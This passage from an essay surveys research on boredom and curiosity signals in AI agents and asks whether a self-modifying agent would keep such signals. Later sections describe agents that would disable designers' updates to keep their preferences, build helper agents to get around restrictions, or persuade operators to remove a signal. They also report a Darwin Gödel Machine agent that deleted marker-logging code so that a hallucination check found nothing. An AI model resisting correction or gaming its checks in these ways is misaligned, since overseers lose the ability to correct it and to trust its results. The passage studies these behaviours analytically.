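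A self-modifying agent could undo any of these measures. If it can edit its boredom signal, it may also be able to edit the list of approved activities, or restore the signal after someone removes it. Limits and removal work only if the agent can't or won't reverse them.

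## Does a boredom signal stop artificial learners from getting stuck?

Designers sometimes reward an artificial agent for surprise so that it keeps exploring, but this reward can also get it stuck. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Yuri Burda and colleagues put a television in a virtual maze and gave agents an action that switched it to a random channel. An agent's intrinsic reward increased with its error in predicting what it would see next. Because the next channel was always unpredictable, switching channels kept producing reward, and agents took much longer to learn the way to the goal. Researchers call this the noisy-television problem.

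Schmidhuber's 1991 remedy, rewarding learning progress instead of error, removes the television's attraction in principle. If the television switches at random among ten channels, the agent guesses the next one wrong 90% of the time, however long it watches, so it makes no progress and gets no reward.

In practice, the agent has to estimate its progress from a limited number of guesses. Suppose it compares its error rate over the last 100 channels with its rate over the 100 before. Chance alone will typically make the two rates differ by about 0.04. If the agent counts every drop as progress and ignores every rise, it receives a reward of about 0.017 per comparison from the television, forever. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) mentions a real case of this. In WorldLLM, a language model keeps written hypotheses about its environment and explores to improve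 them. Rewarding prediction error worked best, and rewarding learning progress did worse because of problems with estimating that progress.

A boredom signal that tracks learning progress has the same problem. If it reacts quickly, the agent will treat a run of bad luck as a dead end, and if it reacts slowly, the agent will waste time on real dead ends.

### A learner that tires of its own habits

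Yu, Chang and Kanai (2019), in *Boredom-Driven Curious Learning by Homeo-Heterostatic Value Gradients*, built a learner with an explicit boredom mechanism. It has two models of what happens next. The forward model, P, predicts the next state from the current state and the agent's action. The meta-model, Q, sees only the current state, so it learns what usually happens there given how the agent usually behaves. The gap between them is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two predictions match:

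L = D<sub>KL</sub>[P(next state | state, action) ‖ Q(next state | state)]

Training the meta-model shrinks this gap. Yu and colleagues call this devaluation and equate it with boredom, because an outcome loses value as the agent comes to expect it. The agent's reward is its devaluation progress, the amount by which a training step shrinks the gap:

reward = L<sub>before</sub> − L<sub>after</sub>

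Suppose the agent stands at a fork where left leads to an orchard and right leads to a lake, and the forward model already predicts this correctly. The meta-model gives each destination a probability of 50%, so going left has a gap of 1 bit. If one training step raises the orchard to 80%, the gap falls to 0.32 bits and the agent gets a reward of 0.68. If the next step raises it to 95%, the reward is only 0.25. The meta-model now gives the lake a probability of 5%, so going right has a gap of 4.3 bits. A training step that raised the lake to 30% would give a reward of 2.6, so the agent should turn right.

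The meta-model learns the agent's habits as well as the layout of the world. If the agent alternates between the orchard and the lake, the meta-model eventually gives each a 50% probability, the gap stays at 1 bit, and the reward stops. In front of a noisy television, both models should eventually predict the same spread of channels, so the reward should fade there too. Yu and colleagues didn't test this, because their simulator had no randomness.

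The simulator was a square in which one point attracted the agent, like the bottom of a valley, and others repelled it, like hills. The agent got no reward from outside. It had 30,000 steps to collect experience, and then trained its forward model on that experience for another 30,000. Yu and colleagues ran each version 128 times and measured the forward model's error on examples spread evenly over the whole space:

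| What guided the agent's actions | Final error |
|---|---|
| Devaluation progress (boredom) | 1.24% |
| Learning progress of the forward model | 1.29% |
| Rewards copied from the boredom agent's runs | 1.30% |
| Random rewards | 1.63% |
| Nothing (random actions) | 22.1% |

The agent that acted at random fell into the valley and mostly stayed there. The boredom agent and the agent rewarded for learning progress both escaped and explored about the same amount of the square. Boredom's advantage over learning progress is statistically clear but only 0.05 percentage points.

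The agents with copied rewards are a bigger problem for the case for boredom. They received rewards drawn at random from what the boredom agent had earned at the same point in its training, regardless of what they did. They also couldn't plan ahead, yet they did almost as well as the boredom agent. Most of the improvement over random actions therefore seems to come from rewards that keep changing the agent's behaviour, and only a little from the boredom signal identifying which activities had gone stale.

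### Removing boredom from a maze explorer

Erraqabi, Machado and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal Abstractions-Augmented Temporally Contrastive Learning*, tried removing a boredom term from a learner while leaving the rest in place. Their agent builds an internal map of a maze, on which places lie close together if the agent can travel quickly between them. It earns more the further it ends up from its starting point, measured on the map. The boredom term shortens the routes that it travels often. If φ(s) is the position of place s on the map, the agent adjusts the map to reduce the average length of its recorded routes:

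boredom term = average of Σ ‖φ(s<sub>k</sub>) − φ(s<sub>k+1</sub>)‖

Suppose an agent's reward for taking a path equals the path's length on its map. If a familiar corridor is 10 units long and a side passage is 6, the agent prefers the corridor. Once repeated trips have shrunk the corridor to 5 units on the map, the side passage gives the larger reward.

With the boredom term, the agent fully explored three small mazes. When Erraqabi and colleagues set the term's weight to zero, the agent explored only one arm of a T-shaped maze, stopped at the end of the first corridor in a U-shaped maze, and stopped after the second room in a four-room maze. They show this with pictures of the learned maps but give no numbers for how much of each maze the agent covered.

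This is the most direct evidence that deleting boredom can leave a learner stuck, and a self-modifying agent could delete it by changing one number. But when Erraqabi and colleagues let the agent start anywhere in the maze, so that it no longer needed to explore, its map was still misleading without the boredom term. A bad map may therefore account for some of the failure. The agent's main reward also never fades by itself, so an agent rewarded more for travelling further will repeat its longest route unless something makes that route less valuable. A simple count of visits might have done that too.

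A design from 2025 copies human boredom more closely but shows less about its usefulness. In *The Regulatory Character of Boredom in AI*, Schöfer, Danckert and colleagues simulated three groups of 75 neurons each, representing engagement, boredom and a control unit. Engagement suppresses boredom, boredom activates the control unit, and the control unit raises engagement. When the researchers gradually reduced the input to the engagement group, its activity fell, boredom rose, and the control unit pushed engagement back up. Boredom subsided once they restored the input.

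The loop works as the theory predicts, but the system has no task and doesn't learn. Its control unit also stimulates the engagement neurons directly, whereas a bored person has to find something more engaging to do. To test whether the loop prevents fixation, the researchers would have to connect it to an agent that could get stuck.

### An alarm and a distracting display

A reward for exploring can lead an agent astray even if the agent maximises it perfectly. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, show this with a machine whose alarm will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. When the machine starts, the agent chooses one of two permanent modes. Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, but then turns off a display. Play keeps the display on but never gives the answer. The display responds to button presses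 with digits and colours, following a partly random rule the agent already knows. The agent can observe the alarm in both modes.

Viteri and colleagues compare two policies by asking whether the record collected under one could stand in for the record collected under the other. A decoder takes the first record and produces an approximation of the second. It can use randomness, but it isn't given the identity of the world the agent is in. One policy is at least as good as another if, in every possible world, the decoder's approximation becomes arbitrarily close once the first policy has collected enough experience. It is strictly better if the second policy is not also at least as good as the first.

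Inspection is strictly better than play. An agent that has inspected can invent realistic display readings, because it knows the display's rule, and it can copy the alarm readings from its own record. An agent that has played can't invent the answer from inspection. After 1,000 silent readings, a world where the alarm rings on the next one looks exactly like a world where it never rings. If the decoder says "it will ring" half the time, it is wrong half the time in both worlds, and any other proportion makes it wrong more often in one of them. If the agent inspects with probability s, the error that remains, however long it waits, is

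error = (1 − s) / 2

Several standard rewards nevertheless favour play. A count-based bonus gives 1/√(N + 1) for an observation already seen N times, which is 1 for the first occurrence and 0.1 for the hundredth. An agent that inspects then sees almost only zeros, while the active display is more varied. Over any period of 64 steps or more, every policy that maximises this bonus skips the inspection.

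A reward for surprise leads to the same choice because, as in the noisy-television problem, each reading of the display's random colours is worth one bit even though there is nothing left to learn about them. A reward for empowerment, which measures how much the agent's actions can influence what it observes next, also favours play, because pressing buttons changes the digit only while the display is on.

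Rewarding information gain works much better. It favours inspection over any finite period, and also whenever the agent discounts later rewards. It fails only if the agent adds up undiscounted rewards forever, because every policy then earns the same total of 2 bits. Waiting in silence eventually teaches the agent nearly as much on average. With the starting probabilities that Viteri and colleagues use, the chance that the alarm will still ring after ten silent readings is only 1 in 1,025. The failure is mild and counts only because the criterion requires success in every possible world, however unlikely. Viteri and colleagues also prove that if the number of possible worlds is finite and the agent gives each some probability, total information gain rewards every real improvement in exploration.

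Another of their examples matters more for boredom signals that track learning. An agent doesn't know the values of four bits, so it considers 16 worlds equally likely. One option reveals all four bits at once. The other reveals three of them, one at a time, and never the fourth. Suppose the agent's reward is the total change in its probabilities. Learning everything at once raises one world from 1/16 to 1 and lowers the other fifteen to 0, for a total change of 1.875. Learning one bit at a time gives a change of 1 for each bit, for a total of 3. An agent that values later rewards nearly as much as immediate ones will therefore choose to learn less. Rewarding information gain instead leads to the right choice, because the first option provides 4 bits and the second provides 3. A boredom signal based on total change in probabilities could therefore fail to steer an agent away from the option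 that teaches it less.

No boredom signal would help the agent that chose to play with the display. It makes that choice on its first step, before anything can become boring, and by the time it gets bored with the display, it can no longer get the answer. Boredom can correct only mistakes the agent can still undo. An agent facing irreversible choices has to work out beforehand what it would learn from each option.

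Viteri and colleagues also construct a score that rewards every improvement under their criterion, but they show that no algorithm can calculate such a score accurately for every policy, even with only two possible worlds. Practical agents will have to use rewards that sometimes mislead them, which is a reason to give them another way to notice when they are stuck.

### Repetition in language-model agents

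Language-model agents often get stuck in a simpler way, by repeating an action that has already failed to produce new information. Chen and colleagues define a loop as an agent making the same tool call with the same arguments and getting the same result. Forgetting is one cause. When they sampled Qwen3-8B's next action from 300 partial histories, it repeated its latest call 3.3% of the time with the record of that call and 48.8% without it. But agents also repeat calls they can still see. When the agent worked from summaries, it repeated a call that still appeared verbatim in its context in about a quarter of runs.

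Their remedy, DeLoop, uses the agent's own loops as training examples. Whenever the agent repeats a useless call and later does something different, the program pairs the two actions. For the agent that kept searching for the same unmarked server, the repeated search is the bad example and marking the server is the good one. Training then makes the good action more likely and the bad one less likely in the situation just before the loop. Nobody has to label the examples or check whether the agent solved the task.

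Chen and colleagues compared this with several other remedies on the same tasks, with the agent working from summaries:

| Remedy | Tasks with a loop | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3% | 25.1% |
| Block exact repeats | 46.7% | 25.3% |
| Prompt the agent to reflect when stuck | 55.3% | 24.3% |
| Penalise loops during training | 15.0% | 24.7% |
| DeLoop | 6.1% | 25.9% |

The blocker refused repeated calls and returned the earlier result. The agent still tried to repeat a call in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without the blocker. An outside rule like this one, or the OpenHands flag for four identical results, can interrupt a loop without making the agent less likely to start another. The OpenHands flag also misses an agent that alternates between two useless searches, because that agent never gets the same result four times in a row.

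DeLoop cut the agent's average number of steps per task from 15 to fewer than 5, but the agent solved hardly any more tasks. Runs with loops had failed more often than runs without them (85% against 68%), but hard tasks may cause both loops and failure. Larger models benefited more, perhaps because stronger models are better at finding an alternative. Training reduced the share of tasks in which Qwen3-32B looped from 38.5% to 12.9%, and raised the share it solved from 37.7% to 44.8%. As Elpidorou's definition of boredom implies, a push to do something else helps only if the agent can find something else worth doing.

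After training, the agent made fewer repeated calls, and the share of them that returned new information rose from 29.9% to 69.8%. A good boredom signal should have this selective effect, since checking a changing web page twice can be useful. A version trained on a wider mix of tasks also looped less in four other environments, though its success rate fell slightly in two of them.

It's unclear whether DeLoop gives an agent a boredom signal. It changes which actions the model prefers, but Chen and colleagues didn't look for an internal state that rises as a task stops offering anything new. DeLoop does show that training can remove most exact repetition without anyone adding a separate signal.

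### Drifting into a pattern

Exact loops are easy to detect, but agents can also repeat themselves inexactly. In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta gave two language models long, simple tasks, such as harvesting a resource without exhausting it or keeping two quantities near their targets despite random disturbances. The models often did well at first, then began to oscillate needlessly or pushed one quantity far past its target. They usually didn't recover, even though they had plenty of room left in their context windows.

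Pihlakas and colleagues offer two hypotheses for the failures. The models may have started to continue the pattern of their own recent actions instead of following the instructions. Long, monotonous tasks may also push a model into something like human stress, boredom or tiredness. If the second hypothesis is right, boredom would be causing the failures, and a stronger boredom signal might make them worse.

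These tasks also show that an agent can repeat an action without being stuck. Keeping a quantity at its target may require the same small correction hundreds of times. A signal that penalised repeated actions would interfere with these corrections, while one that compared the agent's results with its goal could allow them.

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compares how people and models choose their own goals. In a game, 175 people and several models repeatedly picked one of six potions and tried to guess its recipe. They had 144 free choices, then took a surprise test on all the recipes. Nobody was rewarded for learning more than one recipe.

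| Player | Chose the same potion again | Correct while playing | Correct in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 54% | 40% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53% | 70% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 87% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 7% | 16% |
| Qwen3 32B | 94% | 68% | 19% |
| Centaur | 35% | 26% | 17% |

GPT-5 typically found one recipe and brewed it over and over. This was a good strategy for succeeding as often as possible, so it isn't necessarily fixation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a clearer case of fixation, because it kept choosing the first potion on the list even though it almost never got the recipe right. Asking models to reason step by step didn't reliably help. GPT-5 became even more repetitive, while Gemini switched more often than people did.

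Centaur, a model trained to imitate people in psychology experiments, switched potions more often than people did but learned only roughly one recipe in six. Switching is useful only if the agent first stays long enough to learn something. Gemini switched about as often as people and learned nearly everything, although the researchers had added nothing to make it switch. Most of these models are from 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about the best models now, but the results show that similar training can produce very different habits.

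Agents with no task may find their own activities instead of getting stuck. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, gave six models a memory and a way to message an operator, and told them they could do what they wanted. In 18 runs of ten cycles each, seven agents carried out projects, four ran experiments on themselves, and seven philosophised about their own nature. One of OpenAI's models spent its ten cycles designing an algorithm in which simulated ants leave repellent trails on bad routes.

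The agents didn't sit idle, and the software's warning about overly similar reflections rarely appeared. But ten cycles gives boredom little time to develop, and the prompt described the agents as designed for "continuous exploration". Some models also chose the same kind of activity in all three of their runs. An experiment that ran for thousands of cycles without that prompt would better test whether agents get stuck.

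### Sampling without curiosity

Amayuelas, Schmidhuber and colleagues argue that the variety in language-model agents' behaviour isn't curiosity. A trained language model is a fixed function from the text in its context to probabilities for the next word. Raising the randomness, generating many answers and picking the best, and searching through a tree of possible answers all change how the agent samples from this function, but they don't improve the agent's model of its environment.

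On one account, a curious agent must predict how its environment will respond to its actions, improve those predictions from what it observes, choose actions partly because it expects to learn from them, and keep what it has learned after the observations have left its context. A fully open-ended agent must also choose for itself what to investigate.

Their example is an agent studying a new material. An agent that only produces many varied hypotheses tests them in any order. A curious agent works out what each hypothesis predicts for each possible experiment, then runs the experiment whose result would best distinguish between them. If two hypotheses both predict that the material will melt at 200 degrees but disagree about whether it conducts electricity, the curious agent tests its conductivity first.

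The main objection is that language models do learn within a task, since their predictions improve as observations accumulate in the context. Amayuelas and colleagues largely accept this, but reply that the agent doesn't choose its actions to improve those predictions, and that it loses the improvement when the observations drop out of the context. The DeLoop experiments support the second point, since removing a single record made the agent about fifteen times as likely to repeat itself.

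Amayuelas and colleagues' claim that better prompting can't fix these failures seems too strong. An agent could keep written notes of its hypotheses and choose each experiment based on which hypothesis it would rule out. WorldLLM does much the same without changing the model's weights, and Amayuelas and colleagues count it as meeting all four requirements. Their criticism therefore applies to how people usually build these agents, not to what a system containing a fixed language model can do.

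An agent doesn't need curiosity to avoid getting stuck, because a boredom signal doesn't have to predict where the agent would learn more. An agent that fails the test for curiosity could still leave dead ends reliably, though it might try many others before finding something useful.

### What a fair test would look like

No experiment described here compares a boredom signal with its main rivals on the same tasks. Yu and colleagues compared boredom with learning progress, but only in a world without noise. Erraqabi and colleagues removed boredom without replacing it. Chen and colleagues compared an external blocker to training against loops, but tested neither a novelty bonus nor a signal that rises as learning slows.

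A better experiment would start with several copies of one agent, all with the same model, memory and computing budget. One copy would get a boredom signal that tracked its recent learning and reward, another a bonus for new observations, and another an external loop detector. A fourth would get nothing. The tasks would have to include different kinds of trap:

- In a dead end that always returns the same result, all three mechanisms should help.
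- In a dead end that returns random results, the loop detector would see no exact repeats and the novelty bonus might reward the agent for staying. The boredom signal should do better here if it can distinguish noise from progress.
- In a task that pays off only after many identical attempts, such as retrying a connection to a server that is restarting, the boredom signal could make the agent give up too early.
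- In a steady job with nothing left to learn, the signal should let the agent continue for as long as the work pays.

Researchers would need to count solved tasks as well as loops, since DeLoop nearly eliminated loops in its smallest model without solving many more tasks. They should also tune each mechanism with equal care, because a badly chosen threshold could make any of them look useless.

Amayuelas and colleagues propose a test for curiosity that would also work for boredom. They would offer an agent actions of similar value for its task, see whether it prefers the more informative one, and then switch off the intrinsic signal to see whether the preference disappears. To test boredom, researchers could switch off the boredom signal halfway through a long task and see whether the agent still leaves dead ends. If it does, the rest of the agent has learned to leave them without the signal,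 and a self-modifying agent could delete the signal without getting stuck on similar tasks.

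## Would an agent that can edit the signal keep it?

Whether an agent keeps its boredom signal depends on how it judges a future in which it has become a different agent. It might delete a signal it needs to avoid getting stuck, or keep one it could manage without.

### Omohundro's argument

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that almost all self-improving systems will protect their utility functions from modification. An agent chooses its actions, including changes to itself, by how well they serve its present goals. If it gave itself new goals, its future self would pursue those, and the present goals would probably go unmet. In a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro gave the example of a book-loving agent that acquires the goal of burning books at a malicious arsonist's suggestion. It would then destroy the books it used to love, so it has good reason to guard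 against the change beforehand.

In the same way, an agent that wants a varied history should expect a version of itself without that preference to fill the future with repetition. But this protects boredom only if boredom is one of the agent's goals. Omohundro also expects self-improving agents to remove anything they consider irrational in themselves, and boredom can look irrational. His example of irrationality is someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and so drives in circles, using time and energy without being better off.

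A bored agent might drive the same route between cities. If it wants variety, the trips satisfy that want and are not irrational. If its only goal is to sell insurance and a switching rule keeps sending it to the next city, the trips may be a waste by its own standards, and Omohundro's argument becomes a reason to delete the rule.

Omohundro allows three exceptions, including a contrived utility function that refers to its own contents and an agent that deletes part of its utility function to save storage because it never expects to use that part. For example, an agent that was sure it would never face a repetitive task could delete its dislike of repetition to save storage.

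In the third exception, which Omohundro credits to Carl Shulman, an agent deters attackers by visibly giving itself a desire for revenge, even if taking revenge would leave it worse off. Removing boredom could work as a similar commitment. Suppose two agents claim the same mine, and whichever waits longer gets it. An agent that could prove it had deleted its boredom might get the mine without waiting.

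### Three ways to judge an edit

Everitt and colleagues turned Omohundro's argument into a mathematical model and found that it holds for only one of three kinds of agent. At each step, an agent in the model chooses an ordinary action and also chooses its policy (the rule that picks its actions) or its utility function for the next step. It can choose any policy or utility function, including its current one, which leaves it unchanged.

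All three agents add up the utility they expect at each future step, with later steps counting for less:

value = u(step 1) + γ × u(step 2) + γ<sup>2</sup> × u(step 3) + …

Here u and the discount factor γ are both between 0 and 1. The agents differ in which utility function they use for u and which policy they expect to be following by then.

| Agent | Scores the future with | Expects to act on | Attitude to editing itself |
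|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The utility function it will have then | Either policy | Seeks it |
| Ignorant | Its present utility function | Its present policy | Indifferent |
| Realistic | Its present utility function | The policy it will have then | Avoids harmful edits |

Everitt and colleagues prove a theorem about each agent. The hedonistic agent can do no better than to adopt a utility function u′ that gives everything the maximum score of 1. If π′ is the policy of always adopting u′, then for every other policy π and every history h,

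V<sup>he,π</sup>(h) ≤ V<sup>he,π′</sup>(h) = 1/(1 − γ)

where V<sup>he</sup> is the value as the hedonistic agent calculates it. With γ at 0.9, the maximum is 10, and the agent gets it whatever it does afterwards. The result doesn't depend on whether the agent foresees how the edit will change its actions, which is why the table has "either" for its policy.

The ignorant agent doesn't see that editing itself will change how it acts. Take two policies, π and π̃, that are identical except that they make different edits to the agent at one step. The ignorant agent gives them the same value:

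V<sup>ig,π̃</sup>(h) = V<sup>ig,π</sup>(h)

An ignorant agent has no reason to damage itself or to avoid damage. For example, an ignorant Mars rover would not try to avoid driving into a rock and breaking its own computer, which Everitt and colleagues count as self-modification.

The theorem about the realistic agent supports Omohundro. Let π<sub>1</sub> be the agent's original policy, and π<sub>t</sub> the policy it has at step t, after any edits. If π<sub>1</sub> was optimal, then

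Q<sub>1</sub>(h, π<sub>t</sub>(h)) = Q<sub>1</sub>(h, π<sub>1</sub>(h))

where Q<sub>1</sub> is the value of an action according to the original utility function. So however often the agent has edited itself, its next action is worth exactly as much by its original standards as the action its original policy would have chosen.

The proof works by contradiction. Suppose the agent is about to adopt a policy that would act worse than the original one after some observation, however unlikely. The agent gives every observation a nonzero probability, so the new policy has a lower expected value than the old one, and an optimal agent wouldn't choose it. The same reasoning applies at every later step. The theorem covers only situations that the agent can reach, so an edit could still make it behave badly in situations that never arise.

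This narrows Omohundro's claim considerably. He expects nearly any sufficiently powerful system to have a drive to protect its goals, but in the model a hedonistic agent of unlimited intelligence still abandons them. Whether an agent keeps its goals depends on whether it foresees the effects of its edits and judges them by its current goals.

### Deleting a preference for variety

Suppose an agent has ten steps to fill and doesn't discount later ones. A varied programme scores 0.8 per step. Its favourite activity scores 1 the first time and 0.3 each time after that, because the agent dislikes repetition. If it deleted this dislike, the favourite activity would score 1 every time, and the agent would do nothing else.

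With the preference in place, the agent chooses variety and scores 10 × 0.8 = 8. If the agent deletes the preference, it spends all ten steps on its favourite activity. The new utility function gives this future 10, and the old one gives it 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The three agents therefore judge the edit differently:

| Agent | Value of keeping the preference | Value of deleting it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 8 | 10 |
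| Ignorant | 8 | 8 |
| Realistic | 8 | 3.7 |

The hedonistic agent deletes the preference and the realistic agent keeps it. The ignorant agent expects to go on choosing varied activities either way, so it may keep the preference or delete it by accident. If it deletes the preference, it scores 3.7 by its old standards.

The hedonistic agent would remove anything that lowered its score, including boredom. If it could rewrite the whole utility function, it would assign the maximum score to every outcome.

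The realistic agent protects its varied future, but not necessarily the signal that produces it. Everitt and colleagues point out that some edits are useful, such as those that make an agent compute faster without essentially changing its behavior. Suppose monitoring its own boredom lowers the agent's utility by 0.05 per step, and a fixed timetable would give it the same variety. Replacing the monitor with the timetable would raise its total utility over ten steps by 0.5, so the agent should do it. It would still prefer variety but would no longer have a signal that rises when an activity goes stale.

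The agent would also resist acquiring a taste for variety. Everitt and colleagues warn that if learning changes a realistic agent's utility function, the agent will want to turn itself into one that doesn't learn. A realistic agent that explored only as a means to something else would therefore try to avoid the change Yudkowsky thinks humans went through, of coming to want novelty for its own sake.

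### Deleting a switching rule

A switching rule has no such protection, because it isn't one of the agent's goals. Everitt and colleagues warn that forced exploration typically lowers expected utility, so realistic agents may modify themselves to stop exploring.

Suppose an agent has 100 steps left and a known option that yields a reward of 0.6 per step. The agent thinks an untried option has a 0.001 probability of yielding 0.9 per step and otherwise yields 0.3. Its boredom rule will force it to try the untried option once, which would reveal that option's reward.

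By the agent's own beliefs, the try itself pays 0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.3 = 0.3006, about 0.2994 less than the known option. In return, the agent has a 0.001 chance of gaining 0.3 on each of the 99 remaining steps, which is worth 0.0297. The rule therefore has an expected value of

0.0297 − 0.2994 ≈ −0.27

A realistic agent deletes the rule to save 0.27. If the untried option yields 0.9, the agent forgoes 100 × 0.3 = 30 and never finds out, because it could have learned this only by trying the option.

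Deleting the rule is still reasonable if the agent's probability of 0.001 is accurate. If a thousand agents faced such choices, about 999 would save 0.3 each by deleting the rule and one would lose 30, leaving them about 270 better off in total. The deletion is a mistake only if 0.001 is too low, as it might be for an agent with a dogmatic prior.

The agent also doesn't need the rule when exploring is a good idea, because it would choose to explore anyway. A rule that overrides an optimal planner is therefore either redundant or, by the planner's own estimate, harmful. The planner would keep the rule only if doing so had no downside.

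A real agent can't calculate everything, so it has a better reason to keep the rule. Suppose it finds from its records that options it had given a probability of 0.001 turned out to be good 2% of the time. At 2%, the forced try is worth about 0.3 instead of −0.27. The agent could correct its estimate for every untried option, but keeping a rule that makes it try a neglected option now and then might take much less computation. The agent has this reason only if it recognises that its estimates are unreliable, and it gets little evidence of that if those estimates keep it from exploring.

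*On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) describes a similar conflict between an agent's immediate utility and its ability to learn. An agent may accept an edit because it fits existing data better or runs more efficiently, even though the edit also lets the agent choose from an ever wider range of models. When that range is wide enough, many models, including bad ones, fit any finite set of data, and the agent is no longer guaranteed to learn from the data. Deleting a switching rule reduces the data the agent gets rather than its ability to use it, but either edit can look like an improvement when the agent makes it and still leave the agent unable to discover its mistakes.

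### Agents that make mistakes

Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent knows what every edit will do, which is unrealistic. A coding agent tidying its own repository might remove a stuck flag without realising that the flag affected its behaviour. It would then behave like the ignorant agent, even if it judged every other edit correctly.

The theorem also assumes that the agent always picks the best available action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, dropped this assumption. Their agent starts out choosing actions whose value is at most ε below the best possible. They prove that self-modification can make this small error grow exponentially. In the worst case, the expected loss in value from step t onwards is, to within a constant factor,

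loss = min(ε/γ<sup>t−1</sup>, 1/(1 − γ))

The reason is that the agent discounts the future. Suppose its discount factor γ is 0.9 and it makes errors of up to ε = 0.01. Its discounted total is at most 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. An edit that made the agent useless from step 67 onwards would lose up to 10 as valued at step 67, but at most 10 × 0.9<sup>66</sup>, or slightly less than 0.01, as valued at step 1. The agent might therefore accept that edit, or one that deleted its preference for variety from step 67.

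This hardly matters if the agent's discounting reflects what people want from it, since they then care little about step 67. Tětek and colleagues are worried about designers who do care about that step and added the discount because planning far ahead takes too much computation. Their result is also a worst case. It shows that Everitt's guarantee disappears once the agent makes small errors in choosing actions, but not that a typical agent would deteriorate so badly.

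Other kinds of error are less dangerous. If the agent's utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 at each step, but the agent optimises it exactly, it loses at most 2 × 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.2, however long it runs. Such an agent protects its slightly wrong goals as carefully as it would protect the right ones. An agent that likes variety slightly too much would stay that way instead of gradually becoming chaotic.

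The line between what an agent wants and how it decides is also less clear than the two examples of deletion suggest. In the version of the model without self-modification, Everitt and colleagues note that any policy is optimal for some utility function, such as one that assigns maximum utility whenever the agent does what the policy prescribes. One could therefore describe a rule that makes an agent switch after four identical results as a goal of doing so. A realistic agent would protect the switching if it were a goal, but could delete it if it were a rule.

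An observer couldn't tell the two versions apart by watching the agent work, since both switch at the same moment. They would differ only when the agent got a chance to edit itself. For an agent with an explicit utility function, designers can decide which version to build. It is much less clear how the distinction applies to a language model, which has no separate file where it stores its goals.

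Tětek and colleagues raise a related problem with the boundary between an agent and its surroundings. The model gives the agent special actions for editing itself, but a real agent can also change itself by influencing its operator or exploiting a bug. It may be impossible to define which of its actions count as self-modification. An agent might lose its boredom signal without editing it, for example by persuading its operator that the signal wastes money.

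### Resisting correction

The same incentive that makes a realistic agent keep its preference for variety also makes it resist people who want to change that preference. Suppose the designers of the agent in the ten-step example decide that it should do one job all day, like the weld inspector, and prepare an update that removes its dislike of repetition. By the agent's present standards, the update would reduce the value of its future from 8 to 3.7, so it would give up as much as 4.3 to stop the update. If disabling the update took resources worth 2, the agent would disable it, because it would end up with 6 instead of 3.7.

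None of the three agents combines a stable preference with openness to correction. The ignorant agent wouldn't resist the update, but it might also delete the preference by accident. The hedonistic agent would delete the preference and might then resist anyone who tried to restore it, because restoring it would lower its score again. Everitt and colleagues consider this the most worrying case, since in the worst outcome the agent cares only about surviving to enjoy its perfect score.

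Designers might instead want to stop an agent from deleting a switching rule, because they trust the rule more than the agent's beliefs. Omohundro doubts that such restrictions would work on a capable agent. If deleting something serves the agent's goals, the agent will look for a way around any barrier. If people made it feel revulsion at changing its own code, it might build other agents to do the computations it can't. An agent that couldn't remove its boredom rule could build an assistant without one and give it all the tedious work.

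*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes another way correction could fail. Human feedback works only if the agent can still learn from it. An agent that edited itself to do better on its current tasks might become so hard to change that feedback no longer affects it, even if it never tried to resist.

A safer design would therefore have to make the agent indifferent to authorised changes while keeping it from making careless ones. Tětek and colleagues leave such mechanisms out of their model and consider the problem far from solved. For boredom, a switching rule might be easier to correct than a preference for variety. A realistic agent won't try to keep a rule it regards as a nuisance, although it may try to stop people from restoring it.

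### Programs that rewrite their own code

Some agents can already rewrite large parts of themselves. Schmidhuber's original proposal, the Gödel machine, changes its own code only when it can prove the change will help, but such proofs are almost never available in practice. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces proof with testing. The system starts with one simple coding agent built around a fixed language model. In each round, an agent edits its own code to produce a new agent, which the system tests on programming tasks. The system keeps every working agent in an archive, and any of them can be the parent of the next one.

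After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of its test tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of problems from real software projects, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a benchmark with tasks in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. Zhang and colleagues also tried versions that explored less:

| Which agent produces the next one | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
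|---|---|---|
| Any agent in the archive, with good and neglected ones favoured | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Always the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Without the archive, the system made almost no progress. But the archive also lets the system return to an earlier agent after a bad edit. Always building on the best agent keeps this backup while giving up most of the exploration, so the difference between 39.7% and 50.0% is a better estimate of what exploration contributes. Exploration seems to help because good agents can have mediocre ancestors. Twice on the way to the best SWE-bench agent, an edit produced an agent that did worse than its parent, and a system that always built on the best agent would probably have abandoned that line.

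This is evidence that a self-improving system benefits from exploring, but not that an agent would choose to keep exploring. An outer loop that the agents couldn't edit maintained the archive and selected the parents. An agent could rewrite its own tools and working methods, but it couldn't stop the loop from trying neglected agents in the archive.

In another experiment with the same system, agents could edit a warning signal. The language model sometimes made up results for tests it had never run. Zhang and colleagues wanted the agents to fix this, so they had the software insert markers whenever an agent really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was faking tool use. The researchers hid the function that checked for the markers and told the agents not to change the markers.

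One agent reached the maximum score of 2.0 after only two edits in its lineage. It had removed the code that logged the markers, so the check found nothing, even though the model could still invent results. Another agent scored 1.67 with changes that addressed part of the real problem.

The markers were a warning system for the researchers rather than one of the agent's own drives, and the result comes from one agent in one run that tested each agent on only three tasks. Still, a boredom signal could disappear in the same way if disabling it raised the agent's score.

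### When agents can edit how they explore

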